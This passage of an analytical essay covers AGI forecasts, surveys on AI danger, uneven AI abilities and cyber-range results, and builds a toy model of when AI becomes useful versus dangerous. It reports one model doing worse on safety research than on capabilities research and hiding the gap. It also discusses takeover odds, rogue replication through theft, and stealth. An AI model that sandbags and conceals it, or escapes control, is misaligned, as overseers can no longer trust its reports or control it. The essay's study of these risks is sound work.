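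### Forecasts checked against results

Nobody can check the dates in this table yet, but some other forecasts by the same groups can now be checked. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median expert guessed 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

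The panel's forecast for an eight-hour horizon looks worse. The median expert expected AI to reach it in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. METR's November result was a horizon of about a working week at 50% success, which suggests around ten hours at 80% success. AI has therefore probably passed eight hours already.

The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems. The problems change over time, so AI could score lower on later sets.

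AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, highlights that the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that forecast.

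Todd, who is on the institute's panel, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. Experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and by Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd also underestimated AI, forecasting a score of 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

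Some forecasts, however, predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025, Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes that month. The forecasters in the AI Futures Project's survey were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the wider economy.

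Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found little sign that people with early dates for AGI understand AI better. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores mean for real work, and so give AGI dates that are decades apart. The panel's mistakes are therefore good evidence that AI will reach the remaining test-based milestones earlier than the panel predicts, but much weaker evidence that the panel's AGI date is too late.

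### Two dates from Google DeepMind

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis have each given a date for a milestone of their own. In an interview, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. He means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

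Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). His definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognition, including the creativity of the best scientists, while Legg's minimal AGI requires only the abilities of a typical person. Hassabis suggests testing whether an AI that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

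Hassabis's AGI is much closer to what Legg calls "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so even if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2026, full AGI would arrive at the end of 2029 or later. In 2026, Hassabis forecast AGI for 2028 to 2029. He therefore expects the harder milestone sooner than Legg does, unless Legg has since shortened his interval.

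*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier interview in which Hassabis said AI was "pretty far away" from the kind of inventiveness he was discussing, then estimated that AGI was three to five years away. The post is sceptical of this estimate, partly because many similar predictions have already failed.

Neither date is a good guide to when AI becomes useful for research. Legg's forecast implies that minimal AGI has not arrived yet, but METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably.

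### Questions about danger

Surveys about danger usually ask for the chance of a bad outcome without specifying how capable the AI would be. The safety leaders' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. In an earlier forecasting tournament, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. These figures combine beliefs about what AI will be able to do, what goals it will have, and how well people will prepare.

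The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* is unusual in covering both AGI and loss of control. Its 111 respondents, who worked in or had studied national security, answered between April and July 2026. Their median best guess for AGI was 2032. A third expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. The other two-thirds evidently expected either that people would keep control for several years after AGI or that AGI would come later than the median.

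Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the survey's organisers, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that respondents are "very confident" that AI will be outside human control within ten years, but the survey's figure of 33% does not support that.

The survey's question about biological weapons came closer to a danger threshold. A third of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop one, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. But a meaningful increase in risk could fall far short of making a catastrophe possible, and some respondents thought physically producing and spreading a pathogen was still the main obstacle.

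AI researchers more often link the danger to a particular ability. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The same ability makes AI useful for safety research. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then at research. In four interviews, participants expected the tasks AI can complete to grow from an hour or two to research projects of 40 hours or more. AI has since reached about 40 hours on METR's software tasks, though not on open-ended research.

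The interviews don't show where along this path AI could cause a catastrophe. Interviewees disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from companies or governments. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal connections and recommendations, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

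The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on how long AI will take to get from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research for his answer. Shlegeris declined because he worried that it might depend on "finicky details" of how the question defined the two levels, but he did put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%.

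## Evidence that AI abilities are uneven, and what this does to a single threshold

An AI is often far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a pattern that researchers call a jagged profile. For example, it might be able to break into a company's network but not manage a research project. Surveys ask when AI will reach some level of ability, which assumes that an AI has a single level. Anyone who puts a jagged AI on a single scale has to decide how much each ability counts, and that decision can change which threshold seems to come first.

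### Where the term comes from

The term "jagged" became common after a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in how to use it. On 18 tasks involved in developing and selling a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the work, finished it 25% faster and produced results that graders rated about 40% better.

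The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, although it didn't look any harder. Consultants had to combine a company's financial data with notes from interviews to recommend a strategy. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

How hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. This result is more lasting than GPT-4's particular failures, which no longer matter much because the model is long out of date. The result is a problem for every threshold that compares AI with a human role, because people judge a colleague's abilities from a few examples, and the same habit misleads them about AI.

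### The case for a single scale

There is also good evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, the scale behind several of the estimates of acceleration at Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. In a simple version, the model's expected score is

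1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above it should score about 88%. Some models have taken several benchmarks, which lets Epoch AI work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other. It can then compare models released years apart that never took the same test.

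A single threshold works well only if models that are good at one thing are usually good at others, and mostly they are. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories, so a model's rank in mathematics, for example, is a good guide to its rank in programming.

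In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single weighted sum of models' benchmark scores, with every benchmark weighted positively, accounted for about half of the variance between models. Only one other pattern could be distinguished from noise, and only barely. Models that ranked high on it were good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, which is why the pattern is called "Claudiness".

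These results probably overstate how closely abilities are linked among the models available at any one time. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations when a benchmark covers a long period. For the two thresholds, differences among the best models of the same year matter more. Epoch AI also had to fill in many missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the profiles look more alike than they are.

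Epoch AI describes two possible reasons that scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

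In a deep world, Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars would be about right, and nobody could build an AI with the useful skills but without the dangerous ones. In a contingent world, a developer could in principle train an AI that can do alignment research but can't hack. Companies have little commercial reason to do that, because customers also value the ability to find flaws in software.

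Even if one scale ranks models correctly, a one-point gain may not mean the same increase in capability everywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model determines how far apart the scores are. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was sensitive to this kind of assumption, and an estimate that puts the danger threshold 20 points above the useful one would be too.

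### Different horizons in different fields

A correlation compares models with each other and doesn't show how uneven one model's abilities are. A model can rank first on every test and still be much better at some kinds of work than others.

In 2025, METR compared AI time horizons across different fields and found very large gaps. On many coding and reasoning tests, the best AI of the time could handle tasks that take people an hour or more. When it had to operate a computer through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would, its horizon was only about two minutes. METR thought poor tools might partly explain this.

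However, horizons in most of the fields were growing at similar rates. If that continues, a thirtyfold gap is a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and nearly three years at the older one of seven months. A single scale can therefore describe the trend in every field fairly well, but an estimate based on it of when AI will reach a given level in one field can still be off by years.

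The problem is worse when the scale has to include people. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, whereas many AI models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models fits both tasks. The threshold for top-expert-dominating AI avoids this difficulty because an AI must match the best people at virtually everything, so its weakest ability determines when it qualifies.

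### Ten abilities instead of one

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten equally weighted abilities taken from the theory behind most modern human intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
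| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The overall score more than doubled in two years, but the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia", because the AI has to relearn the context in every interaction. They warn that an AI scoring 90% overall would still be severely limited if the missing 10% were this kind of memory. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts.

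An ordinary average doesn't capture that, because strength in mathematics makes up for weakness in memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a family of averages that penalise weak abilities by different amounts. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, each between 0 and 1, the average with exponent p is

((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p = 0.5, it scores 49%. As p approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any ability score is zero, so GPT-5 scores 0% because its memory score is zero. If its memory score were one out of ten, the geometric mean would be about 49%. The right value of p depends on the job. Memory hardly matters for answering a single question, but it could determine whether an AI can run a project for months.

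In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but other tests suggest which scores have changed since. The best models scored only about 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* puts the time between the two results at six months. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra is therefore probably much better than GPT-5 at reasoning about new problems, but even a perfect score for that ability would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60.

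Astra's score rose to 99.9% when OpenAI supplied the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Unlike the test organisers' harness, OpenAI's preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as a reason to give the model less credit. The result also shows that ordinary software can partly make up for an AI's poor memory, though perhaps only within a single task. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) notes that Astra invents its own notation to solve a problem but can't carry it over to the next one.

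AGI Society also lists scores for Astra that range from 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. This spread is weaker evidence of uneven abilities than it looks, because the tests differ in difficulty. Nobody can tell whether 41.4% is a weakness without knowing how well people would do on each test.

### An AI that can't keep a shop

Running a small business is a harder test of memory and judgement. An AI called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and hires its human staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but then forgotten it, and someone had to remind it of the rules.

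The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Huxiu attributes this to poor judgement, including falling behind on the rent and approving time off without question, but *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reports that the staff were content. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that a café run by another AI usually makes fewer than ten sales a day, and that on many days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

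The losses alone are weak evidence, because many new shops run by people also lose money, and nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager for comparison. Forgetting a policy is more informative, because we would expect it from a system that scored zero on long-term memory, and few human managers would do it.

Rogue replication, as METR uses the term, includes an AI supporting itself after escaping from its developer. An AI that can't run a café would struggle to do this honestly, but if it were good enough at hacking, it could steal money or computing power instead.

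### Cybersecurity in December 2026

AI has improved quickly at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that time horizons in cybersecurity were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Horizons would grow nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and about sixfold at the faster one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded AISI's earlier projections.

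In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's smaller simulated company network from start to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

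AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do on an undefended network, but weaker evidence of what they could do against a company that was watching for them.

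AI hacking ability is uneven too. In the tests on real software and hardware reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings may measure something other than difficulty for AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expected that some dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. These include AI that can conduct complex attacks on power grids or financial systems, AI that can engineer a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and AI that can keep itself running and defend itself indefinitely. The Astra models may be close to the first kind, although the evidence comes from a simulated company network rather than a power grid. Astra also fell well short on usefulness, since it did worse on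 safety research than on comparable capabilities research and hid the difference.

That doesn't put Astra past the danger threshold, which also depends on precautions. But an estimate based on Astra's average ability would understate how good it is at hacking.

### A worked example

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on Carlsmith's essay that treating capability as one-dimensional was "obviously an oversimplification". He accepted it in a toy model as long as people remembered it was a simplification.

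The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI has a score for each of four skills, and people summarise its capability as the average. Automated alignment research requires coding, research judgement and long-term memory, each at 60 or above, so the weakest of the three determines when the AI becomes useful. A catastrophe requires only hacking, at 80. If all four skills are equal, the AI becomes useful at an average of 60 and dangerous at 80, so there is a 20-point range in which it is useful but not yet dangerous.

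Now suppose that the AI's hacking is always 25 points above its average, its coding 15 above, its judgement 10 below and its memory 30 below. Its memory doesn't reach 60 until the average reaches 90, but its hacking reaches 80 when the average is 55. The danger threshold now comes 35 points before the useful one, even though the job and the catastrophe require the same scores as before.

More generally, let U be the score the job requires and V the score that is enough for a catastrophe. If the weakest skill the job needs is s points below the average, and the strongest skill that suffices for harm is e points above it, the width of the range is

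(V + U(−1)) − (s + e) = (V − U) − (s + e)

The order reverses whenever s + e is larger than V − U. Here s + e is 55 and V − U is 20, so it reverses. The table shows how the result changes with what people do and what the catastrophe requires.

| Case | Average at which AI is useful | Average at which AI is dangerous | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All skills equal | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Uneven skills | 90 | 55 | −35 |
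| Uneven, and people make up for its memory | 70 | 55 | −15 |
| The same, and better security raises the hacking score needed to 100 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Uneven, and people make up for its memory and judgement | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Uneven, and a catastrophe needs all four skills at 80 | 90 | 110 | 20 |

The most doubtful assumption is that hacking alone is enough for a catastrophe. Many of the routes to a takeover that Karnofsky, Cotra and Greenblatt describe would also require planning, secrecy and sustaining an operation for months. If a catastrophe needs all four skills, poor memory delays the danger as much as the usefulness, and the range is as wide as for the AI with equal skills. METR's finding in early 2026 that agents were weak at stealth and strategic judgement is a reason to think the four-skill case is closer to the truth for an AI acting alone.

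It is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal group or a hostile government can supply the planning and memory that the AI lacks, just as a researcher can. In the last row of the table, people who did so would lower the danger threshold from 110 to 65 if they still needed the AI to code at 80, and to 55 if they could also do the coding themselves.

### People who fill the gaps

Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay said that people working with an AI can compensate for its weaknesses, which might widen the range in which it is useful but not yet dangerous. The commenter had AI advisers in mind, and added that developers would have to make sure safety work benefited more than other work.

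OpenAI's research intern already works this way, as does the AI that has helped Anthropic roughly double its pace. But people's time then limits the uplift, and they have to know where the AI's gaps are. In the 2023 experiment, the consultants were supposed to catch GPT-4's mistakes, but on the harder task many trusted it.

Software can fill some gaps with less effort. For example, developers often give a model a very long text, such as all of a project's code, in place of a real memory. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. If companies solve the memory problem, AI could become much more useful for long research projects within months, but any catastrophe that only the lack of memory had prevented would become possible at the same time.

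People can also choose jobs that suit the AI they have. Finding and repairing software flaws mainly requires hacking and coding, the two strongest skills in the example. If the job requires a score of 60 in both, the AI can do it once its average score reaches 45. That is 10 points before its hacking becomes dangerous and 45 points before it can do alignment research alone. The repairs would also raise the hacking score that an attacker needs. This works only if defenders use the AI before attackers do and install the repairs in time, but old equipment in hospitals and power plants can take years to update.
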